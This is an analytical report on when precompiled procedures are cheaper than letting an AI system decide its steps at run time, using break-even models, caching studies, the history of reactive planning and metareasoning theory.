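# Fixed Procedures or Run-Time Self-Direction: How the Breadth of Tasks Decides Which Is Cheaper

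## Fixed procedures, run-time self-direction and the breadth of tasks

Software that automates work can follow a procedure its builders fixed before any task arrived, or it can decide during each task what to compute, in what order and for how long. Both designs are old, but language models, which are trained on text and now do a good deal of office work, have made the choice a financial one because every step a model handles costs money.

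A company might use a system to approve invoices from a supplier that always uses the same form. The system reads the invoice number, date and total, compares the total with the purchase order, and approves or refuses the invoice. A scientist might instead want help finding out why a battery loses capacity in cold weather. For this job, the system might start with published measurements, find that two of them conflict, and look for a difference in the test conditions. Nobody could have written down that last step beforehand, because it depends on the results of the earlier ones.

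A short program can handle the invoices. It costs something to write and almost nothing to run. A program for the battery question would need a branch for every turn the inquiry could take, and most of the branches would never run. The cheaper design therefore seems to differ between the two jobs. A plausible explanation is that the tasks differ in how varied, changeable and uneven they are, but this is hard to test until those terms are defined exactly.

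### The two designs and what they cost

A fixed procedure, also called a compiled policy, is a way of handling tasks that someone settled in advance, such as a lookup table, a program or a set sequence of model calls. It can give different answers to different inputs, but the method for producing them stays the same at run time, that is, while a task is under way. With run-time self-direction, a system chooses during a task which computations or steps to carry out and when to stop.

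Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, divides systems built on language models into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code sets the order of the steps and calls the model at fixed points, while in an agent the model picks the next step as it goes. Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that people use the word "agent" in many senses and assume that everyone shares theirs. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to begin with the simplest thing that works, often a single model call, and warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. This advice is based on work with dozens of teams, but the guide gives no measured comparison.

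Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text that is often part of a word. Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model rather than training it, varies widely even on the same task. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) lists costs for several models that each wrote simulation scripts from the same three prompts, ten times per prompt. GPT-4o produced 4,381 output tokens and cost 7 cents in total. GPT-5.4 on its "High" setting produced 369,079 and cost $5.64, about eighty times as much, almost entirely because its output was longer. These figures don't measure quality, and a longer run may well produce a better script. For agentic runs, the researchers cut the ten attempts to one because tool calls and intermediate reasoning used so many more tokens.

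Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tried the opposite strategy. They had a language model write a program once, for 9,600 tokens, and then ran the program without the model. The 400 test tasks required a system to pick the right software function and fill in its parameters from a request in plain language. Calling the model afresh cost roughly 550 tokens a task, so the program repaid its cost after about 17 uses. That number is its break-even count:

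break-even count = cost of building ÷ (cost per use of deciding at run time − cost per use of the fixed procedure)

After 1,000 uses, the program had consumed one fifty-seventh of the tokens. It completed 96% of the tasks, which is enough for some jobs but not others. The 9,600 tokens don't include human work. The method needs a written specification and a set of reference answers for checking the program, so it breaks even only after more than 17 uses.

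Self-direction also has overhead, because choosing what to compute takes computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define metareasoning as reasoning about reasoning, which lets a system control its deliberation by weighing the benefits of further computation against the resources it uses. They add that doing this perfectly is seldom useful, because the weighing takes time and is often a harder problem than the original one. Theorists define the value of computation as how much one more computation should improve a decision, less the value of the resources it uses. They call a program bounded optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run for a given range of tasks.

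### Variety, drift and heavy tails

A task distribution is the set of tasks a system meets and how often each occurs. Its breadth has three parts, which can change independently.

Variety is the number of kinds of task that need different handling. A thousand invoices with different totals are one kind if the same check works for all of them. Variety affects whether each program is used often enough to break even. Suppose, at the token costs just given, that every kind of task needs its own 9,600-token program. A thousand tasks spread evenly over 20 kinds give each program 50 uses, well past the break-even count of 17. If the same tasks are spread evenly over 200 kinds, each program gets only five uses, and calling the model every time is cheaper.

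Tasks that sound narrow can involve a lot of variety. Trooskens and colleagues also tested their method on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, in many formats and with poorly scanned text. A program controlled the order of steps and called a language model to find the fields on each page. This approach scored 80.0% on the key fields, level with a model that handled each invoice directly. Dividing the work this way was sensible because the steps were the same for every vendor, while the way the fields had to be read varied.

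Drift is change over time in the tasks or in what counts as handling them correctly. For example, a supplier may redesign its form, or head office may lower the sum above which a manager must sign. When the signing limit drops, the invoices look the same as before, but the old program keeps approving some that now need a manager's signature. Drift shortens the useful life of a fixed procedure, and a procedure that goes out of date after ten uses never reaches a break-even count of 17.

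"Heavy tail" can describe how often tasks occur or how much effort they take. In a frequency tail, many rare kinds of task together make up much of the work. At a help desk, password resets might fill a third of the day, and questions that each come up once a year might fill the rest. In an effort tail, a few instances need far more computing than the others, just as a programmer might fix most bugs in ten minutes but spend two weeks on one. Either tail can occur without the other. The help desk's rare questions may all take two minutes, and a single program that searches for proofs may finish in a second on most inputs but run for days on a few.

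A tail in frequency and a tail in effort cause different problems. With a tail in frequency, nobody has stored a procedure for the case at hand. With a tail in effort, the procedure may be good, but it is hard to know when to stop, and a fixed budget wastes computing on easy cases and cuts off hard ones. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. This condition is close to a tail in effort but weaker, because the number of steps can be unpredictable even if it always falls between three and six.

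### Four things a system might decide

Self-direction comes in degrees, and a builder can grant one kind of choice while withholding the others.

| What the system might decide | If the builder settles it | If the system settles it |
|---|---|---|
| How much to compute | Every task gets the same budget | Easy tasks end early and hard ones run on |
| Which method or tool to use | One method serves for everything | The system matches a method to the task |
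| What steps to take | Code lays down the sequence | Each result shapes the next step |
| What goals to pursue | A person assigns the task | The system picks its own tasks |

Real systems mix fixed procedures with run-time self-direction. Anthropic's guide describes a workflow called routing, in which a classifier sends common questions to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a stronger model. The system chooses the method, but the code fixes every step that follows. In another pattern, a central model splits a job into subtasks and assigns them to other models, so it decides part of the sequence within a structure the programmer wrote. Even an agent is partly fixed, because training sets its model's parameters before any task arrives. A system can therefore be called self-directed only with respect to a particular kind of decision.

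Evidence about one kind of decision may not apply to another. An experiment showing that a model saves money by reasoning briefly on easy questions wouldn't show that it also saves money by choosing its own tools, because the mistakes have different consequences. Reasoning for too long wastes some tokens, whereas a bad early step can spoil every step after it. A model's skill at choosing steps also doesn't show that the model, or anyone paying for it, would benefit if it chose the goal.

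### The dispute over reactive planning

AI researchers disagreed about a version of this choice in the 1980s. In the standard design of the time, a planner computed a sequence of actions that would provably reach a goal, and a simple "executive" carried it out. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, gave four reasons to doubt this design. Computing such plans is intractable, and other agents change the world while the plan runs. The plan must also spell out every detail because the executive is so simple. Finally, something has to connect a symbol in the plan, such as "block A", with a particular object on the table.

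Agre and Chapman (1987) had already built an alternative, *Pengi*, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A visual system picks out what matters at the moment, such as the bee that the penguin is chasing, and a logic circuit uses this to choose the next move, without a plan or an explicit model of the game. Pengi shows why the four kinds of decision need separating, because it chooses each move during play but does so with a circuit that its builders had finished before the game began.

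Rodney Brooks took a similar approach with robots. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described machines made of parallel parts, each connecting perception directly to action, and reported that they ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models and denied critics' claim that he rejected every inner model of the world. A later historical study, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his denial.

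This work was called reactive planning, which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes as reacting promptly to the input with little or no planning ahead. Agre and Chapman thought the name was a contradiction in terms. The purest example was Marcel Schoppers's "universal plan", which assigns an action to every situation a system could meet. In 1989, AI Magazine (*Vol. 10 No. 4*) published Matthew Ginsberg's attack on the idea, replies from Chapman and Schoppers, and Ginsberg's answer to both.

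Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, used a counting argument to conclude that a system needs to do some of its thinking at run time. A system with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has a basic actions and can combine them, each situation allows 2ᵃ responses, so there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. An engineer could build a plan as a circuit of g two-input gates. Each gate is one of 16 types and takes its inputs from sensors or other gates, and each action is controlled by a sensor or gate, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ such circuits. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g must grow on the order of 2ⁿ. Thirty sensors give more than a billion situations, and each additional sensor roughly doubles the size of the circuit.

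Chapman (1989) argues in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure. By the same reasoning, he argues, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg's example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! (362,880) situations to provide for. In one day Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks. Its central circuit had 152 gates, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

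Blockhead manages this with a few movable markers on its view of the scene. One marks the block to copy next, a second finds a block with the same letter, and a third moves to the top of any pile on that block. Blockhead clears the pile one block at a time, puts the block it wants in place and moves up to the next letter. It handles a vast number of arrangements the same way, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the pile.

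Chapman had the stronger argument about the size of the table, and his example matters for the definition of variety because it shows that the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to the number of kinds of task. But he also wrote that describing and exploiting such regularities is most of the work of designing a system like Pengi, so the saving at run time requires more work at design time. He granted that Pengi suits a single domain, does not improve with practice and is blind to certain novel situations. Ginsberg accepted planning ahead for reasonably likely contingencies, and even for vaguely likely ones. The two men were closer than their titles suggest, since both left rare and new situations as the weak spot of stored responses. Neither gave any cost figures.

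In *The Compilation of Decision Models* (a paper from the same period, though the online copy dates from 2013), Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz tried to quantify the tradeoff between computing each decision and looking it up. They compared the two designs on decision quality, delay and memory use. In their analysis, the better design depends on the values of these three factors, and it may be best to store only part of the available evidence.

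### From tools to agents

The later dispute over whether AI tools turn into agents began with concerns about safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for ignoring the distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky's 2012 text, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, gives the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do with it. A tool calculates which action would score highest and reports the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could remain a tool and would be safer that way.

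Karnofsky had found one earlier answer to this idea, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky called the passage vague. It moves from choosing computations, the first row of the table, to having goals, the last row, and that step needs its own argument. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* discussed the proposal at length, calling it a planning "Oracle". Since then, Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* has argued that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, has argued that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

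Karnofsky and Anthropic use "agent" differently. Karnofsky's agent acts in the world to maximise some quantity. An agent in Anthropic's sense chooses its own steps, but it may be working on a single bug report that a person gave it, with a programmed limit on the number of steps.

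## Theory: when storing an answer beats working it out

In a comparison presented at the 1989 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Heckerman and colleagues chose a decision simple enough to analyse completely. They left out the cost of building the lookup table, which is a large part of the total cost when a language model writes the procedure. Including it gives a rule for choosing which kinds of task should have a fixed procedure.

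### The diagnosis model

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an infection that nobody can observe directly. The doctor relies on m findings, such as a fever or a positive test, each either present or absent. Heckerman and colleagues assume that the findings are independent given the diagnosis. Among infected patients, knowing whether someone has a fever doesn't help predict their test result, and the same is true among uninfected patients.

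Each finding then multiplies the odds of infection by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that finding in an infected patient divided by its probability in an uninfected one. The logarithm of the ratio is the finding's weight of evidence, and weights add where ratios multiply. The doctor should treat if

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ > W*, where W* = ln(p* ÷ (1 − p*)) − ln(prior odds)

Here p* is the probability of infection at which treating and not treating are equally good. If one patient in ten is infected, the prior odds are 1 to 9. If p* is one half, the threshold W* is ln 9, or about 2.20. Three findings with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and ½ have weights of 1.39, 1.10 and −0.69. Their sum is 1.79, which is below the threshold, so the doctor doesn't treat.

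A system that computes adds up all m weights when the patient arrives. For a system that compiles, a designer picks n of the findings in advance, works out the sum for every possible combination of them, and stores "treat" or "don't treat" for each. Each further finding doubles the number of combinations, so n findings have 2ⁿ, as with Ginsberg's sensors. The table needs more than a million entries for 20 findings, while the system that computes stores only m weights. The designer therefore usually leaves some findings out and accepts slightly worse decisions.

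### What each design is worth

The measure that Heckerman and colleagues use is net inferential value, the worth of a design over its whole working life:

net inferential value = r × (expected value of one decision − cost of delay) − cost of memory

The factor r converts the value of one case into the present value of all the cases the system will handle. The harm from delay can depend on whether the hypothesis is true (a slow answer does more harm if the patient is having a heart attack), so it is an average over both possibilities.

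They assume that delay grows in proportion to the number of findings. In simplified notation, it costs a per finding when the system computes and a smaller amount, b, when it looks the answer up. Memory costs k per item. If V(m) is the value of a decision based on all the findings and V(n) the value of one based on the stored findings, compiling is better when

r × [(a·m − b·n) − (V(m) − V(n))] > k × (2ⁿ − m)

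The left side is the time saved on each case minus the value lost by ignoring some findings, all multiplied by the amount of use. The right side is the price of the extra memory. Heavy use favours the table, but only if the time saved is worth more than the accuracy lost.

The designer starts with no stored findings and repeatedly adds the one that raises the net value most, stopping when no single addition would raise it. This method can stop too early, because two findings may be worth storing together when neither is worth storing alone.

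A designer can also replace the table with a tree that checks one finding at a time. In the paper's example, the system acts at once if finding 7 is present. If not, it checks finding 3, and only if that is present does it check finding 6. The tree has seven nodes and the full table for three findings has eight entries, so the tree saves little space here. With more findings it can save a lot, because it needs no further branches once a finding determines the action.

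### Sixteen findings or fifty

The number of findings the table needs depends on how evidence strength is distributed among them. Heckerman and colleagues tried three made-up distributions. In the most favourable, a few findings were decisive, and a table of about 16 findings lost less than 1% of the value of computing with all the findings. In the least favourable, most findings were weak, and the table needed about 50 to keep the loss to 1%. A table of 16 findings fits in 8 kilobytes, while a table of 50 takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 141 terabytes.

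Both tables cover the same yes-or-no question but differ in how many findings can change the answer. The researchers drew the patterns as straight lines, assumed symmetry to keep the algebra manageable, and left the comparison with real domains for later.

Storage has also become cheaper since 1989. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, put disk storage at $20 a terabyte in 2025. At that price, the 50-finding table would cost roughly $2,800. Ten more findings would raise the cost to $2.9 million, so cheaper disks move the limit by only a few findings. Even the 50-finding table would not be worth buying, because the alternative is to add up 50 numbers. Storing an answer becomes attractive when working it out takes a lot of computation.

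Using a production record of 2.07 billion image requests, Zheng and colleagues estimate that regenerating images from their prompts would cost over 100 times as much as storing them. Storing the compact intermediate result from which the generator produces the final picture, and redoing just the last step on request, cost roughly half as much as storing whole images.

### A break-even model

For software that handles office tasks, memory is seldom the main expense. Somebody, or some language model, has to write and check each procedure, and the procedure is useful only until conditions change. The model that follows is this report's own, with round numbers chosen for illustration. It replaces memory with a building cost and the system's lifetime with the time until conditions change. Compiling a type of task pays when

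expected uses before the type changes × saving per use > building cost

Similar inequalities appear in recent work on language models. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) compares the cost of compiling a web task once with the cost of calling a model every time the task is rerun. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) applies the same accounting to shortened records of a model's reasoning, and notes that the break-even count is finite only if the saving is positive and persists.

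Suppose a procedure takes 10,000 tokens to build and saves 500 tokens per use, so it breaks even after 20 uses. Measured break-even counts range from medians of 10 and 12 in *AgentProofBench* (2026) to about 11,115 for one repair in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026). Suppose also that the frequency of a task type is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common type comes up half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. The M most common of K types then make up H(M) ÷ H(K) of all tasks, where H(n) = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. Zheng and colleagues use the same formula for image requests.

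With 10 types, H(10) is 2.93. If 1,000 tasks arrive before conditions change, the most common type gets 341 of them and the rarest gets 34, so all ten are worth compiling. With 10,000 types, H(10,000) is 9.79. The most common type gets 102 of the 1,000 tasks, the fifth gets 20.4 and the sixth gets 17. Only the five most common types are worth compiling, and they cover 2.28 ÷ 9.79 = 23% of the tasks.

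| Task types | Tasks before conditions change | Types worth compiling | Share of tasks covered | Net saving per task, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 23% | 67 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 51 | 46% | 180 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 510 | 70% | 297 |

In the first two rows, variety alone reduces the covered share from 100% to 23%. It never makes fixed procedures useless, because a few types are still common enough to justify them, but the rare types remain uncovered. With 10,000 types and 10,000 tasks, about nine types in ten will on average come up less than once, and together they make up nearly a quarter of the work.

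The model combines drift and volume into a single number, the number of tasks that arrive before a change. A firm with ten times as many tasks can therefore tolerate conditions that change ten times as fast. Because the sum H grows roughly logarithmically, each tenfold increase in tasks per change adds only about 23 percentage points of coverage. Compiling all 10,000 types would make sense only if nearly two million tasks arrived before anything changed.

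The 1/rank pattern is an assumption. *Cache Optimization Models and Algorithms* (2019) describes measurements of internet traffic in which popularity falls as 1/rank raised to a power that is not always 1. At 10,000 tasks, a power of 0.8 reduces coverage from 46% to 22%, and a power of 1.2 raises it to 69%. The number of types worth compiling changes little (38, 51 and 48 for powers of 0.8, 1 and 1.2), but the common types make up much more of the work when the power is higher. If every type were equally common, nothing would be worth compiling until 200,000 tasks had arrived.

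A tail in effort instead changes the saving per use. A type that comes up only twice is worth compiling if each use saves 6,000 tokens. But the procedure must actually avoid the work. A stored program that searches for proofs still has to search, and it may save nothing on a hard theorem.

To apply the rule, the builder must also know the frequencies. A builder who doesn't can wait until a type has come up 20 times and write the procedure then. By that point the extra spending on run-time work equals the cost of building the procedure, so the total extra spending is never more than twice that of a builder with perfect foresight.

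The inequality identifies the tasks for which compiling a special-purpose procedure isn't worthwhile. A general workflow that makes the same few model calls for every task might handle them, and the inequality doesn't show whether an agent that picks its own steps would do so more cheaply.

### When a task gets the wrong procedure

So far every task has gone to the right procedure. In practice something has to recognise that a new task is of a stored type, which has a cost of its own and sometimes goes wrong. If a fraction e of uses are wrong matches and each causes a loss L, the condition becomes

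expected uses × (saving per use − e × L) > building cost

Suppose discovering and repairing a wrong match takes 10,000 tokens, 20 times what a correct use saves. A 2% error rate then reduces the average saving from 500 tokens to 300 and raises the break-even count from 20 to 34. A 4% error rate raises it to 100. The shares covered, again with 10,000 types, fall as follows.

| Tasks before conditions change | No wrong matches | 2% wrong | 4% wrong |
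|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 41% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 64% | 53% |

At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss cancels the whole saving, so no procedure recovers its building cost, however common its type of task. More use spreads that cost over more tasks, but wrong matches increase in proportion. The highest tolerable error rate is the saving per use divided by the loss per error. A stored procedure can therefore be wrong fairly often if each error is a minor clerical slip, but may have to be almost always right if an error means paying the wrong supplier.

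Researchers can measure this constraint with semantic caches, which store a language model's earlier answers and return one when a new question looks similar enough. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches while limiting wrong answers to a set share of all questions. On web search queries, their own design answered 3.8% of questions from storage with the limit at 0.5%, 6.9% at 1% and 11.9% at 2%. On chat prompts, the figures ranged from 22% to 32%.

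These limits allow more errors than they seem to. If 2% of all questions get a wrong stored answer and only 11.9% get a stored answer, then about one stored answer in six is wrong. Someone looking for a recipe might accept that, but under the 10,000-token penalty above, each use of the cache would on average waste more tokens than it saved.

Drift also makes matching worse. Cui and colleagues tested a cache that set its similarity threshold once, using the first tenth of a stream of questions. When the kinds of question then arrived one after another instead of mixed together, the error rate ended at 11% to 13%, against a limit of 1%. A change in the tasks can therefore both make a fixed procedure obsolete and cause it to be used on tasks it was never meant for.

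Having more stored procedures may also make it harder to pick the right one. Researchers have studied this with "skills", written instructions that a language model can load when a task needs them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a controlled test in which a model picked the right skill 96–98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32, but 92% of the time from 64, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. If all those errors were wrong matches at 10,000 tokens each, a library of 64 would already use more tokens than it saved. Coverage would then stay below about 48% even with 100,000 tasks, compared with 70% in the simple model.

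That is probably too pessimistic. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found that the extra failures in larger libraries came mainly from models that loaded no skill at all. Most of the drop in performance had already appeared at 10 skills. A missed match is much cheaper than a wrong one, because the system then works the task out itself. Missing one use in five would raise the break-even count from 20 to 25.

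Similarity between skills also matters more than their number. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), models chose perfectly among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18–30% when the researchers replaced some of them with skills that closely resembled others in the set. Stored procedures may therefore suit a business with many task types that are easy to tell apart better than one with fewer types that look alike but need different handling.

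### Types that share structure

The main weakness of the worked example is that it treats 10,000 types as 10,000 separate things to build. Types can share structure, as the block arrangements did in Chapman's program.

Even a simple program can exploit such structure. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a cache that, after a few prompts of the same form, uses a language model to write a program for the pattern and runs it on later prompts. Over 10,000 synthetic shopping requests that differed only in details such as the item and price, stored programs answered more than 97%, and about 2% of the results were wrong. A table of exact requests would have treated each new combination of details as a new type. When the verbs varied too, stored programs answered 84% of requests and errors rose.

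A trained network can handle many cases that a lookup table would miss. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million chess positions from online games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches many moves ahead, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network to predict these estimates. The network plays the legal move it scores highest, without looking further ahead. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, although a lookup table made from the same training data would have contained only 1.33% of their starting positions.

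In the break-even model, the network is a single procedure that replaces a huge number of types. But labelling the positions needed to build it took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running on a single processor. This Stockfish setting spends about 1.5 seconds on a move, so it could have chosen about 510 million moves in that time. The network has to play more moves than that before it saves more computing time than the labelling took, even ignoring the time needed to train and run it.

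A variant of the worked example shows when a procedure for a whole family of tasks is worthwhile. Suppose the 10,000 task types belong to ten equally common families, and a procedure for one family takes 100,000 tokens to create, ten times as many as a procedure for one type. It breaks even after 200 uses. With 10,000 tasks, each family comes up 1,000 times, so all ten procedures save tokens overall and coverage rises from 46% to 100%. With 1,000 tasks, each family comes up only 100 times, so none of the family procedures breaks even, though five single-type procedures still would. Shared structure lowers the effective variety, but benefiting from it requires more tasks or slower drift.

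The chess network also remained weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, Ruoss and colleagues rated it at 2299 and Stockfish, with the search setting that had produced the training labels, at 2711. A player rated that far below an opponent can expect less than a tenth of the points. Ruoss and colleagues call the network's play "grandmaster level" because it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the label because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls. They improved a stronger network of this kind through self-play, raising its accuracy on positions with a forced mate in four from 77% to 81%. It still missed about one in five of these positions, which a search can solve by checking the line to the end.

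Some kinds of knowledge share little structure from one item to the next. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced the answers of two language models to the training documents that influenced them. A document tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same mathematical type, often because it demonstrated the method. Answers to different factual questions relied on mostly separate sets of documents. Counting task types may therefore overstate variety badly for sums, but much less for facts such as each customer's delivery terms.

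In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a theoretical reason why training doesn't remove this burden. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, some of them very rare, and proves that if their frequencies have a long tail, a learner must memorise individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. A rare subpopulation may contribute only one example, which can't be inferred from patterns in the common ones, so a network that covers the tail works partly as a lookup table.

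Some tasks have plenty of structure, but their best responses still can't be compressed. In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, Liberatore (2011) proved that some Markov decision processes have short descriptions but no short optimal policy. These processes are a standard way to describe tasks in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and rewards. Even as a circuit, the optimal policy in these cases must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the description, unless the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which theorists think unlikely. Chapman's appeal to structure doesn't rule out these cases, because a small circuit completely describes each of Liberatore's tasks. However, the theorem concerns the hardest cases and exactly optimal choices, so a compact policy that is merely good may still exist, as the chess network suggests.

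A short program can sometimes replace the long table by computing answers at run time. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) compares plans that require reasoning about current knowledge at each branch with plans whose next action can be found quickly. If neither kind may contain loops, some problems have a short plan of the first kind but no short plan of the second. Once loops are allowed, a short ordinary program is enough. The paper's example is DPLL, a classic search algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be true. DPLL is a fixed procedure, but its running time varies enormously between formulas of the same length, so the user must decide how long to let it run.

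## Theory: when it pays to reason about how much to compute

Someone who runs DPLL on a stream of formulas could give each one the same time limit. Alternatively, the program could check for signs of progress as it runs, and continue or stop accordingly. These checks also take computing time, so they are worthwhile only if they save more time than they take.

### The value of a computation

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. In words, their measure is

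value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action that looks best now − cost of the computation

A computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, however much it reveals.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. The first site has a one in eight chance of holding gold, worth 5. The second has an even chance of holding silver, worth 3, and the third has an even chance of holding copper, worth 2. An empty hole is worth 0 and not digging is worth 1. The robot can test the sites before it decides. These tests are physical, but the same model covers calculations.

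Without any tests, the silver site is the best choice, at an average of 1.5. A perfect test for silver raises the average to 2, because half the time the robot digs up silver worth 3 and otherwise it settles for 1. The test is worth running if it costs less than 0.5. A perfect test for copper is worth 0.25 at the start. If the robot has already found silver, the copper test is worth nothing, because copper is worth less than silver even when the robot is certain to find it. If the silver test was negative, the copper test is worth 0.5.

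Suppose the robot has five units of time, the silver test takes three, and the copper test and an imperfect gold test take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. From Conitzer and Sandholm's figures, this plan averages about 2.28. A robot that always ran the silver and copper tests would average 2.25. Choosing the second test based on the first result raises the average by only about 1%, and the gain disappears if making the choice lowers the average by more than 0.03.

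### The best program a machine can run

The value of computation assesses one step at a time, while Russell and Subramanian assess whole programs. In symbols, their bounded-optimal program is

the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of all programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the average value of the outcomes when M runs program l in those environments, including any harm from slow answers.

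Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three other standards. A perfectly rational system takes the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do in a complicated world because choosing takes time. A "calculatively rational" system eventually finds what would have been the best choice when it started, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computation and action for each decision, and finding that combination also takes time. Bounded optimality requires only the best program the machine can run, so at least one program always meets the standard.

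The best program may be a lookup table, a search, or a search with a rule for when to stop. Metareasoning and fixed procedures can therefore overlap, since a programmer can write a stopping rule before any task arrives that still gives different tasks different amounts of computing. Russell and Wefald also described how to do parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that the running program only has to estimate quickly what each computation would achieve.

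Russell and Subramanian then found the best programs for a simple machine that runs a sequence of decision procedures, each with a known running time and average quality. If the machine knows its deadline, or if each second of delay reduces the decision's value by the same amount, the best program runs a single procedure on every task. With a fixed loss per second, this is the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the value lost while it runs. The machine gains nothing by varying its effort, because in this model quality depends only on the procedure, so no task benefits more than another from extra time.

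When the deadline is uncertain, running a sequence of procedures can do better than running the best single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads the zip code on each letter and has to act when the next letter arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and the slower networks were more accurate. A sequence that starts with a quick network and continues with slower ones is more likely to have an answer ready when the next letter comes. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine. When the gaps between letters were more irregular but had the same average length, the sequence performed almost as before and its lead grew.

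The sorter's builder fixes this sequence in advance. The amount of computing varies from letter to letter only because new letters interrupt the sequence, and the machine never estimates whether more computing would help.

A builder can manage without knowing the pattern of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian's "universal" program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. They show that, on a version of their simple machine that is four times as fast, this program always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual pattern and run on the original machine. The universal program still needs a signal to stop, which is either a deadline or, if time only costs money, a target quality that someone has to set.

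### When a check pays for itself

The mail sorter's tasks differ in how much time they allow, but in other settings tasks often differ in how much they benefit from more computing. The following example was invented for this report and uses round numbers.

Suppose a system has a quick answer to every task and can spend 4 on extra computing. On a share h of tasks, the extra computing improves the answer by 10, and on the rest it adds nothing. A perfect check, costing 1, shows which case applies. The average net gain per task is then

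- never computing: 0
- always computing: 10h − 4
- checking first: h × (10 − 4) − 1 = 6h − 1

Checking beats never computing when h is above 1/6, and it beats always computing when h is below 3/4. Outside that range, one fixed rule for all tasks is better.

| Share of tasks that benefit | Never compute | Always compute | Check first, at a cost of 1 | Check first, at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
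| 10% | 0 | −3 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| 30% | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0 | 5 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

A check is most useful at h = 40%, where the two fixed rules, never computing and always computing, tie at zero. There it saves 2.4 before subtracting what it uses, so a check that uses more than 2.4 never beats both rules. For example, a check that uses 3 beats the first rule only when h is above 1/2 and the second only when h is below 1/4.

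Checking is worthwhile when the value of computing varies from case to case, which is different from having a variety of tasks. A translation service might handle 200 languages, but if a second draft improves every translation by about the same amount, the service should either always write one or never write one. A program that only proves theorems could still save a lot of computation by recognising which theorems are worth a longer search.

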